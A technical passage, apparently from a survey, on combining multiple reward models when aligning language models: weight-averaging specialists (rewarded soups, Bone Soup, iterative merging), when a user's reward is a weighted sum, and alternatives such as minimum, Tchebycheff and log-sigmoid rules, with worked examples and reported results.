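A single λ can't match all of these at once. Let M be the largest factor by which the two curvatures differ on any parameter. Let Δ_1 be how much R_1 falls between the first specialist and the second, and Δ_2 how much R_2 falls in the other direction. The best average then falls short of the best possible network by at most

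w²(1 − w)²(MΔ_1 − Δ_2)(MΔ_2 − Δ_1) / ( [w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M] · [(1 − w)Δ_1 + wΔ_2] )

The proof expresses the shortfall as a variance of the ideal coefficients around the best single λ, then bounds it with a standard inequality for the variance of a quantity with a known range and mean.

With equal weights and Δ_1 = Δ_2 = 1, the bound simplifies to ¼ · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))², which is zero at M = 1, about 0.028 at M = 2 and 0.167 at M = 10. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Either specialist then scores 0.5 on the user's mixed reward, and the halfway network scores 0.75 for any M. The best possible network scores at most 0.778 at M = 2 and 0.917 at M = 10.

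When M is large, averaging can fall further short of the ideal network because some parameters matter almost entirely to one reward and some almost entirely to the other. The ideal network would take each parameter from the specialist trained on the reward it affects most, but averaging moves all parameters by the same proportion, which compromises both rewards. M is hard to estimate for a network with billions of parameters, so the lemma is more useful for explaining when averaging should perform poorly than for predicting how much it will lose.

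Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y:

r_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Both rewards have the same curvature in x, but r_2 has four times the curvature in y, so M = 4. For a user with equal weights, the best point is (2, −0.6), where the user's reward is −2.6. Setting λ = w gives (2, 0), where the reward is −3.5. The best point on the line between the specialists puts weight λ ≈ 0.714 on the second specialist and has a reward of −2.857.

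The best average therefore falls short by 0.257, well within Lemma 3's bound of 0.617 (here Δ_1 = 8 and Δ_2 = 20). Setting λ = w loses 0.9 in total. About 70% of that loss comes from using the wrong coefficient, which the developer can correct without any training, and the remaining 30% comes from the restriction to a straight line.

### Averaging under a KL penalty

Shi and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, averaging the parameters gives the same weighted sum of logits as multi-objective decoding. If fine-tuning changes other layers too, averaging still approximates this sum as long as the specialists stay close, because the Taylor argument also applies to the logits.

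A KL penalty also makes the curvatures more alike. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective for R_i is again β · KL(π ‖ π_i), where π_i is the optimal policy for that objective. Near π_i, the curvature of the divergence depends on π_i but hardly on the reward that produced it. Specialists that stay close to π_ref should therefore have nearly equal curvatures, which puts M near 1 and makes λ = w nearly optimal for the penalised objective. This argument weakens as β gets smaller and the specialists move apart.

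However, Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, the optimal policy may not be among the averages. Their example has three possible answers and three rewards, each of which gives 1 to its own answer and 0 to the others. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. They choose a two-layer network in which every specialist is exactly optimal for its own reward. The averaging weights multiply across the two layers, so the averaged network's logits are (λ_1², λ_2², λ_3²).

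A user with weights (0, 1/3, 2/3) needs logits of the form (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3), since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the policy. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. The sum of the square roots is smallest at t = 0, where it is 0.577 + 0.816 ≈ 1.39. The coefficients must sum to one, so no average gives the optimal policy.

The loss in this example is small. The best average has coefficients of roughly (0, 0.3, 0.7) and gives the answers probabilities of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44, compared with the optimal 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. Its penalised objective is about 0.004 below the optimum, which is 12% of the optimal policy's improvement over π_ref. The theorem shows that the second hypothesis can be false under ordinary training conditions, but the size of the loss in a large network is an empirical question.

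### The experiments of 2023

The true Pareto front is unknown for real tasks, so Rame and colleagues compared their averaged models with retrained ones. Their main language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, to write one-sentence summaries. One reward model scored completeness and the other factuality.

The score for each front is the area between it and an ideal point, so lower is better. On Reuters news, rewarded soups scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, rewarded soups did slightly better, scoring 1.176 to retraining's 1.186. With two training runs, rewarded soups therefore came close to matching retraining, which used a whole series of runs. When Rame and colleagues averaged results over users with every possible weighting of two rewards, retraining needed many more than two runs to match rewarded soups.

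Their sample summaries show what changing λ does. One news story was about vigilante mobs in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness specialist mentioned the killings, the suspected vampires and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The factuality specialist wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. The averaged networks wrote fluent summaries that fell between these two and generally became shorter and vaguer as the factuality specialist's share grew. The factuality reward seems to favour summaries that make fewer claims.

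Results on other tasks depended on how well the rewards agreed:

- In image captioning, Rame and colleagues used standard metrics that compare a caption with human-written ones. For BLEU1, which emphasises precision, and ROUGE, which emphasises recall, averaging and retraining both scored 0.140. Averaging did clearly better than retraining for BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are more alike. Retraining won for BLEU1 and METEOR, a metric that credits synonyms. Training on METEOR had made the other scores worse.
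- In image generation, the two rewards were models of aesthetic quality. Averaging gave a better front than retraining. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the second specialist even raised the first specialist's score on its own reward.
- Adding a third reward, for images that a detector considers safe, reversed that result. Low-quality images were less likely to be flagged as unsafe, so this reward conflicted with the other two, and retraining scored higher.
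- In a simulated running task, one reward was speed alone and the other was speed minus a penalty for forceful movements. Retraining on the equal mixture did slightly better than any average.

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is likely to do worse when rewards are fully antagonistic. Specialists trained on conflicting rewards end up further apart, which makes connectivity less likely to hold, and their curvatures probably differ more, which loosens the bound in Lemma 3. This limitation is serious because conflicts between rewards are the main reason to offer users a choice of weights; if one policy scored best on every reward, it would suit everyone.

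One captioning result also counts against the second hypothesis. Rame and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of BLEU1 and ROUGE, then averaged it with each of the two specialists. This produced a better front than averaging the specialists with each other. They suggested training a few networks on mixtures and averaging those when the budget allows more runs than there are rewards.

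### Training on mixtures before averaging

Xie and colleagues develop this idea without increasing the number of final networks. Their method, Bone Soup, trains each network on a mixture in which one reward has a dominant share b and the others split the rest equally. Let B be the matrix whose columns are these mixtures. A user's weights w are a combination of the columns, w = Bλ, so the coefficients are λ = B⁻¹w.

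In their two-parameter example with b = 0.6, one network trains on 0.6r_1 + 0.4r_2 and reaches parameters (1.8, −0.45), and the other trains on 0.4r_1 + 0.6r_2 and reaches (2.2, −0.71). A user who weights the two rewards equally gets the midpoint, (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly optimal. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gets averaging coefficients λ = (2, −1), which extrapolate beyond the first network.

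The table gives the regret of five users in this example.

| User's weights on r_1 / r_2 | Specialists, λ = w | Specialists, best λ | Bone Soup, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

Bone Soup works much better for users who care about both rewards. It works worse for users who care about only one, because it no longer trains a model on that reward alone and has to extrapolate. Choosing b closer to 1 reduces this problem but makes the method more like rewarded soups.

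Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soup on Llama 2 7B. They scored each front by the area it covers, so higher is better here. Bone Soup raised the score from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness against humour, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two rewards on Reddit summaries. Multi-objective decoding scored about the same as rewarded soups on all three. On question answering with the smaller T5-large, scores rose less, from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality against relevance, from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness against relevance, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality against completeness.

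Retraining's poor scores in the question-answering comparison (0.27, 0.61 and 0.16) may partly reflect how few points its fronts had, two or three against nine to eleven for the others. A front with fewer points tends to cover less area, so the plotted fronts are a fairer guide. Xie and colleagues report that Bone Soup came close to retraining for factuality against relevance and did better in the other two cases.

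It is unclear how much of Bone Soup's improvement comes from training on mixtures of rewards, because the method also moves the merged network 10% to 50% further from its starting point, an amount tuned on validation data. Xie and colleagues found that this step improved the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness. The step probably acts like a weaker KL penalty, and it could also help ordinary rewarded soups.

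Other tests do support the mixtures. On question answering, Xie and colleagues replaced their own matrix design with eight randomly constructed matrices, and all eight ranked above rewarded soups on every pair of rewards. The coefficients matter too. When they kept the networks trained on mixtures but set λ = w, the results were worse than rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair and only slightly better on the other pairs. All of these scores come from reward models, and although GPT-4 also checked one pair of rewards, no people rated the outputs.

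A network trained mostly on factuality, with some weight on relevance and completeness, scored higher on factuality than the specialist trained on factuality alone. The specialist moved away from its starting policy faster and reached the threshold for early stopping sooner. It therefore did not meet the quadratic theory's assumption that each specialist is the best possible network for its own reward.

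### Changing how and when networks merge

*LiNeS* (Wang, Favero and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different repair, scaling the merged changes by depth because a network's early layers tend to hold general features and its later layers more task-specific ones. For rewarded soups, it keeps the change to the first layer as it is, doubles the change to the last, and increases the factor steadily in between. On Reddit summaries with Llama 2 7B, this improved both rewards across the whole range of λ.

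However, this test has no comparison that scales up every layer's change by the same factor, so the improvement may come simply from larger changes. Averaging shrinks the changes. If two specialists move the same distance from the starting point in perpendicular directions, their average is only 71% as far away, and with three specialists it is 58% as far. Rewarded soups may therefore produce networks that stay too close to the starting point, a problem that LiNeS and the extra step in Bone Soup would both partly correct.

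Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, merge the specialists repeatedly during training. Each specialist trains on its own reward for m steps, the developer averages their parameters, and each specialist continues from the average. With m = 1 and simple gradient steps, this is the same as retraining on the weighted sum of the rewards, because averaging one step on each reward from the same starting point gives one step on that sum. If m equals the total number of steps, the specialists merge only at the end, as in rewarded soups. Intermediate values of m let the specialists learn separately without drifting too far apart.

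They compared the methods on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. Higher is better.

| Task | Retraining | Rewarded soups | Iterative merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Rewarded soups matched or beat retraining on all three tasks, and iterative merging beat both. However, for molecules and DNA, the averages include only each model's Pareto-optimal outputs, so they don't describe a typical output. For summaries, both merging methods used the reward models to select the best of seven sets of coefficients, a step retraining doesn't have. Ghari and colleagues also note that their retraining baseline differs from training on a plain weighted sum.

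Their theory doesn't explain why an intermediate m should work best. They prove a bound on the shortfall for convex losses, and under their assumptions it is smallest at m = 1, which favours retraining. They caution that a tighter bound reflects better convergence in training and may come with more overfitting.

Iterative merging also needs the user's weights before training, because every merge uses them. A user with different weights would need a new training run. Rewarded soups and Bone Soup can serve that user by changing λ.

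## When the user's reward is not a weighted sum

Rewarded soups, Bone Soup and the product of policies are all designed for users whose reward is a weighted sum of the proxies. No set of weights describes a user who considers a false summary worthless however complete it is. How much this matters depends on how far the user's reward is from a weighted sum, and on whether the user judges each output separately or the average over many outputs.

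### A test with two lotteries

A sum is the right form for a user's reward over two criteria when the user's choice between lotteries depends only on the chances for each criterion taken separately, not on which results occur together. Decision theorists call this condition additive independence. Peter Fishburn developed much of the theory, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it standard in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives.

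Readers can test themselves with two imaginary summarisers, each of which tosses a fair coin before writing.

- On heads, the first writes a summary that is complete and factual. On tails, it writes one that is neither.
- On heads, the second writes a summary that is complete but false. On tails, it writes one that is factual but incomplete.

Suppose one summarizer writes summaries that are both complete and factual half the time and neither the other half, while a second writes summaries that are complete but not factual half the time and factual but not complete the other half. Each is complete half the time and factual half the time, so a user whose reward is a weighted sum of the two qualities must be indifferent between them. But a user who can only use a summary that is both complete and factual will prefer the first summarizer, and one who wants every summary to have at least one of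 these qualities will prefer the second.

Indifference in all such cases does imply a sum. Let u(a, b) be the user's reward for completeness a and factuality b, and set the reward of some baseline (a₀, b₀) to zero. Indifference means that

½u(a, b) + ½u(a₀, b₀) = ½u(a, b₀) + ½u(a₀, b)

and therefore u(a, b) = u(a, b₀) + u(a₀, b). The first term depends only on completeness and the second only on factuality.

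But these two terms can be curved. A user may care more about completeness rising from 2 to 4 than from 8 to 10, and a weighted sum of the raw scores can't express that. The second test, which checks for this, is whether the user is indifferent between a summary that scores 5 and a coin toss between summaries that score 0 and 10. If the user passes the first test but fails the second, the developer can transform each proxy separately and add the results. If the user fails the first test, no sum of separately transformed proxies will reproduce the user's choices between lotteries. This matters for language models because a policy is a lottery over outputs.

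There is a useful middle case. Suppose the user's attitude to gambles on one criterion never depends on the level of the other. The reward then has the form

u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + k_3u_1u_2

where u_1 and u_2 are functions of one criterion each. A positive k_3 favours the first summariser and a negative k_3 the second. The developer can add the product u_1u_2 as a third proxy, which turns the reward back into a weighted sum, though one of its weights may be negative.

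*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick for reinforcement learning in general, where a designer can add a non-linear combination of the existing features as a new feature. It also describes an extreme version in which each possible state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so that every reward function is a weighted sum of the features. For a language model, that would mean one feature per possible response, and finding the weights would be as hard as writing down the true reward. Whether a user's reward is a weighted sum therefore depends on the proxies as well as the user.

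### When each proxy stands for a person

A developer may also want to combine the preferences of several people, with one proxy for each. John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives conditions under which the combination must be a weighted sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets it out as follows. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so a function V_i exists whose expected value ranks lotteries as that person does. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, a condition called Pareto indifference. Then

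V_group = c + w_1V_1 + ... + w_NV_N

with the same constant and weights in every situation.

Pareto indifference makes the group's value a function of the individual values alone. For each person and for the group, a coin toss between two lotteries is worth the average of the two lotteries' values. The function must therefore preserve these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does so.

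The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Anyone's V_i can be multiplied by a positive number without changing their preferences, so the weights mean nothing until somebody decides how to compare different people's scales. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive. Pitis chose the weak Pareto condition partly to allow a group to count a sociopath's preferences negatively, and ruling that out requires a stronger condition. Finally, the theorem assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to outcomes, and it fails if they disagree.

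Some people will reject Pareto indifference. Suppose one policy uses a coin toss to decide whether to satisfy both of two users or neither, and another uses a coin toss to decide which one of them to satisfy. Each user has a 50% chance of being satisfied under either policy, so the theorem requires the group to be indifferent between them. Anyone who objects to unequal outcomes will prefer the first policy. The two-summariser test has the same structure, with criteria in place of people.

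### Common violations

Conditional criteria are probably the most familiar departure from a weighted sum. The speed of a program matters only if the program gives the right answer, so some developers reward style or length only when the answer is correct. Thresholds are another departure. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power plant that pays a fine for every day on which its pollution exceeds a limit. Getting just below the limit saves the whole fine, and cutting pollution further saves nothing. Diminishing returns are more gradual. A first example in an explanation helps a lot, and a sixth hardly at all.

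The weights can also change with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that safety should weigh heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and much less when a student asks for help with maths. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores each response on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the prompt x and produces 19 non-negative weights that sum to one:

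R(x, y) = g_1(x)R_1(x, y) + ... + g_19(x)R_19(x, y)

Wang and colleagues first had to correct the objectives for length, because most of them correlated strongly with verbosity and combining them with non-negative weights would have kept that bias. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, chosen to make its correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6, and a reward model over 40 times larger scored 89.3. The improvement came mostly from difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while the score on easy chat questions fell slightly. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the gate, because ArmoRM also learned from extra data with separate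 ratings for each objective, and the published comparison has no version with fixed weights.

Gating is a mild violation of the weighted-sum assumption, because the reward is still a weighted sum for any single prompt. The product of policies remains exact if the developer uses the right weights for each prompt, but one list of numbers can't summarise a user's weights across prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns of the same difficulty inside ArmoRM, where any single fixed direction in the network would misrepresent how the model scores. A gate that sees only the prompt also can't express a condition on the response, such as counting completeness only when the summary is factual.

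### Objectives with different discount rates

Weighted sums can also fail when two objectives have different discount factors, as Pitis shows. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of γ = 0.5, and work gives 0.3 on the work objective, which has γ = 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values.

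| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play first, so it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids this in general. If the objectives may have any discount factors, no combined preference can satisfy the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference while also staying consistent over time and depending only on the current state. Letting the weights depend on the past fixes this. At every step, each objective's weight is multiplied by that objective's discount factor. After one day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another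 day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. This requires storing only one extra number per objective.

With this repair, the weight on play relative to work is about 0.003 after ten days, so the agent is still following the first day's plan, regardless of what anyone wants by then. Pitis suggests gradually forgetting the old weights, which gives up a little consistency to let later preferences count. The problem could affect an assistant that acts for months on behalf of people with different degrees of patience, but not a system that gives one answer and stops.

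### Averages and single outputs

Suppose a system can give three outputs to a prompt. Two proxies score the outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the user's reward for each output is the lower of its two scores.

The third output never scores highest, whatever the weights. With weight w on the first proxy, the three outputs score w, 1 − w and 0.4, so one of the first two always scores at least 0.5. Whether passing over the third output is a mistake depends on what the user applies the "lower of the two" rule to.

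| Policy | Average scores | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always output 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Always output 3 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alternate 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

A user who judges averages over many outputs should choose the alternation, which has a higher average score than output 3 on both proxies. If the user instead judges each output separately, they should choose output 3 despite its lower averages, because every output of the alternation is worth nothing to them.

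Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. Mertens and colleagues illustrate the first with a company that processes many videos and cares about average power use and speed. They illustrate the second with a patient who will have a treatment only once. For a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

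When the reward is not a weighted sum, a person's choice can depend on whether they apply it to the average result or to each result separately. Hayes and colleagues use the reward x_1² + x_2² to compare two lotteries. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chances. The second gives (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. The average results are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), with rewards of 18 and about 12, so someone who judges averages prefers the first lottery. Someone who judges each result separately prefers the second, because squaring makes the rare 10 valuable enough to raise its expected reward to 19.4, compared with 19 for the first.

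Reward models score one response at a time, and RLHF maximises the average of those scores. The true reward R*, which scores each output as the user would, therefore belongs to the single-output case. The other case also arises in practice, since a newspaper might want its month's summaries to balance brevity and detail on average. No function that scores summaries one by one can express this preference.

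A user may care about effects over several timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues describe an employer who assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose on one day does immediate harm, while the total over a month and a high average over years each do a different kind of harm. Each effect is non-linear in the dose. They argue that existing methods optimise for one of these timescales, whereas a responsible employer has to consider them all.

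### Which sets of policies still contain the best one

Part of the earlier guarantee still holds for users who judge averages. Let the user's reward be F(J_1(π), ..., J_N(π)), where F can be any function that never decreases when one of the averages rises, and let π_b be the best policy. A Pareto coverage set contains some π′ with J_i(π′) ≥ J_i(π_b) for every i. Then F is at least as high for π′ as for π_b, so π′ is also optimal.

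A convex coverage set only has to serve weighted-sum users, so it may not be enough for others. Outputs 1 and 2 form such a set in the example, and each is worth 0 to a user who takes the lower of the two averages. The user could still reach 0.5 by alternating between them. This agrees with the earlier result that randomising between members of a convex coverage set recovers the whole Pareto front. If the user won't accept a mixture, the best choice is output 3, which the set doesn't contain.

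Even a full Pareto coverage set can fail users who judge each output separately. If a policy sometimes gives output 3, replacing it with output 1 or output 2, with equal chances, raises both average scores. The mixtures of outputs 1 and 2 therefore form a Pareto coverage set, but each of them is worth 0 to this user, who would get 0.4 from output 3. Banning randomness doesn't solve the problem when there are many prompts, because a policy can give outputs like output 1 on half of the prompts and outputs like output 2 on the rest.

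Hayes and colleagues propose a different kind of set for these users, based on whole distributions of results instead of averages. One policy dominates another only if, for every pair of thresholds, it is at least as likely to exceed both, and more likely for at least one pair. The alternation doesn't dominate output 3 in this sense, because it never exceeds 0.3 on both proxies at once and output 3 always does. Their algorithm learned the undominated policies in two small test problems with a handful of possible actions. Doing the same for a language model would require estimating the joint distribution of scores for every candidate policy.

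A developer who knows the user's reward can still serve that user by computing the lower of the two scores for each response and training on it as a single reward. The exact solution under a KL penalty applies to this reward as to any other. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives output 3 about 96% of the time. The developer can't get this policy by weighting specialists, because the product of two perfect specialists gives output 3 at most 16% of the time, whatever the weights.

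The specialists contain most of the information needed, since comparing each one with π_ref recovers its reward up to a constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt. But adding a constant to one score can change which of two scores is lower, so a non-linear reward also requires knowing the zero point of every proxy.

### When a weighted sum is close enough

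A weighted sum may still be a good approximation. Suppose that for some weights w and some constant c,

|R*(x, y) − (w_1R_1(x, y) + ... + w_NR_N(x, y) + c)| ≤ ε

for every prompt x and every output y. Then the policy that is best for the mixture has a regret of at most 2ε.

The proof uses the earlier breakdown of regret into three brackets, except that the mixture's value now includes the constant. The constant doesn't change which policy is best. The outer brackets are averages of the mixture's errors, so neither can exceed ε. The middle bracket is the shortfall on the mixture, which can't be positive because π is the best policy for the mixture. If training falls short of that policy by δ, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. The same argument works with a KL penalty if both objectives include it.

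The bound can't be improved in general. If the mixture scores two outputs equally while the user's true rewards for them are ε and −ε, the policy may pick the worse one and lose the full 2ε. In the three-output example, the best choice is equal weights with c = −0.25. The mixture then scores the outputs 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, while their true rewards are 0, 0 and 0.4. The error is 0.25 on each output, so the bound is 0.5, and the regret is 0.4.

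The words "every output" are essential. If we allow negative weights in this example, the function 2 − 2R_1 − 2R_2 exactly matches the user's reward on all three outputs, so a developer who had seen only these three would find no error. But the function gives 2 to an output that fails on both proxies, and a policy trained on it would produce such outputs whenever it could.

Non-negative weights prevent this failure but not the general problem. Suppose the mixture is right about all outputs except one, which π_ref produces once in a million samples. The mixture gives that output 5, the user would give it −5, and everything else scores 0. The average error under π_ref is 0.00001. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for the mixture always gives the bad output. With a penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy gives it in 2% of answers, and with β = 0.25, in 99.8%. Reward models are fitted to minimise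 average error on the answers that annotators compared, so good accuracy on such data doesn't establish the ε that the bound requires.

We can weaken the condition a little, because the proof only uses the errors on outputs that π_b and π produce. After training, a developer can check the errors on outputs from the new policy π by asking the user to judge samples. The developer can't do this for π_b, which is unknown, so the mixture may still underrate outputs that the user would have liked much more.

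### What the captioning experiments found

Rame and colleagues also scored their averages of the BLEU1 and ROUGE captioning specialists on metrics that aren't weighted sums of those two rewards. The averaged networks consistently outperformed both specialists. The best coefficient depended on which training reward the new metric resembled. For BLEU2, the best averages were close to the BLEU1 specialist.

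This is encouraging, but the metrics are similar. All of them compare a caption with human-written ones, mostly by counting shared words or phrases. BLEU1 counts single words, BLEU2 also counts pairs, and BLEU4 counts sequences of up to four words. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words. A caption that shares many words with the human ones tends to score well on all of them. The test therefore gives little evidence about a user who cares about something the training rewards barely measure, or who has a strict condition such as "worthless if false".

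The starting network may also explain part of the result. It had already been trained to score well on CIDEr, and averaging two specialists that moved in different directions brings the parameters back towards it. That could raise CIDEr whether or not the average was a good compromise between BLEU1 and ROUGE. This effect probably isn't the whole explanation, because Rame and colleagues found similar curves when they retrained networks on mixtures of the two rewards. The average could score higher on CIDEr than both specialists and still be far from the best possible network for that metric.

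### Minimums and thresholds

When a weighted sum fits the user's reward poorly, a developer can combine the proxy rewards with a different rule. The table shows the results of four rules on the same three outputs.

| Rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | How much one unit of each score is worth |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | That equal scores are equally good |
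| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | The chance that each criterion is met |
| First score, if the second is at least 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | The threshold |

Using the minimum of the reward models' scores suits a user for whom strength on one criterion never makes up for weakness on another. But the minimum depends heavily on the models' scales. Adding 5 to every score from one model would leave its predictions of human choices unchanged, but that model would then almost never have the lower score, so it would have almost no effect on training.

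If each proxy stands for a group of people, maximizing the minimum reward means serving the worst-off group, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. MaxMin-RLHF does this for language models. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates the method to a classical theorem that gives conditions under which a player in a game with several payoffs can steer the average payoffs into a target set. The theorem assumes a convex target set and exact best responses. Training a neural network with an approximate value function provides neither, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to deployed systems.

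Tchebycheff scalarisation generalises the minimum. It scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z, which holds the best value of each reward, and picks the policy for which

max over i of w_i(z_i − J_i(π))

is smallest. With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, output 3 has a shortfall of 0.3 and the other two outputs have 0.5, so it wins if mixtures aren't allowed. Every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some choice of weights, which isn't true of weighted sums.

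Even where randomising makes every point on the front reachable with weighted sums, the Tchebycheff rule gives better control over which point is chosen. In the example, a weighted sum switches from always giving output 2 to always giving output 1 as w passes 0.5, and alternating between them is optimal only at exactly 0.5, where all the options tie. Maximising the minimum selects the even alternation. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves both this control and full coverage of the front for a smoothed Tchebycheff rule among policies that satisfy safety constraints.

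Smoothing is useful because the plain rule responds to only one reward at a time, and training can jerk back and forth as the worst reward changes. A common smooth version of the minimum of m scores is

−ν log(exp(−R_1/ν) + ... + exp(−R_m/ν))

*Learning Where to Steer* (2026) notes that such a soft minimum is within ν log m of the exact minimum everywhere, which gives the uniform error that the 2ε bound requires. The soft minimum is never above the exact one, so adding ½ν log m to it keeps the error within ε = ½ν log m. Optimising the soft minimum therefore gives up at most ν log m in the exact minimum, or about 0.035 for two rewards and ν = 0.05.

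Results in simulated environments are mixed. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the weighted sum with the Tchebycheff rule over 11 weightings on a problem whose front has solutions that weighted sums can't reach. The Tchebycheff rule found several of these but still missed part of the front. An algorithm that learns a set of trade-offs directly found most of it, and settled after 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the other two. On a benchmark of resource-allocation problems, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that the smooth Tchebycheff rule was the most robust of the methods tested when the front was far from convex. The ideal point wasn't known in advance, so the experimenters had to keep re-estimating it during training. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, found that training with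 fixed non-linear rules was unstable on robotics tasks. Their method makes the rule smoother when the rewards pull the network in conflicting directions and sharper when they agree.

For language models, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists Tchebycheff rules alongside several other ways to combine many rewards into one number. Lagrangian methods handle thresholds by raising a reward's weight while its average is below the threshold. Because the constraint applies only to the average, single outputs can still fall below the threshold. If a developer maximises the first score in the example and requires the second to average at least 0.4, the best policy gives output 1, whose second score is zero, 60% of the time.

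Dynamic weighting adjusts the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, report that it reached better trade-offs than fixed weights, in fewer training steps, across several datasets and model families. But the changing weights are a training device and don't describe what any user wants. *AETDICE* (2026) takes the user's non-linear reward as given and offers a single framework for learning from recorded data that covers both users who judge averages and users who judge single outcomes.

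### Adding log-sigmoids

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule from an explicit goal: each response should be good on every property. They call a response good on property i if people would prefer it to a reference response on that property. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(R_i − R_i^ref), where R_i^ref is the reference's score. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product, and taking logarithms gives the reward

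u(x, y) = log σ(R_1 − R_1^ref) + ... + log σ(R_N − R_N^ref)

Each term rises almost in a straight line while a response is worse than the reference and flattens out once it is better. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten. Training on the transformed reward raises this ratio by only about 1%. The smaller increase seems more sensible, since people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

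The transformation also favours balanced responses. For example, if one response beats the references for helpfulness and harmlessness 90% of the time each, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, their raw scores both sum to 4.39. But the first has a 0.81 chance of being good on both and the second has a 0.45 chance, so the transformed reward favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

This rule is still a sum with one term per proxy, unlike the minimum, which cannot be written that way. The earlier results for weighted sums therefore apply to the rule, provided that the developer transforms the proxies before training the specialists. The rule accounts for diminishing returns and ranks single responses as a product would, but a user with this reward would be indifferent between suitable versions of the two coin-tossing summarisers.

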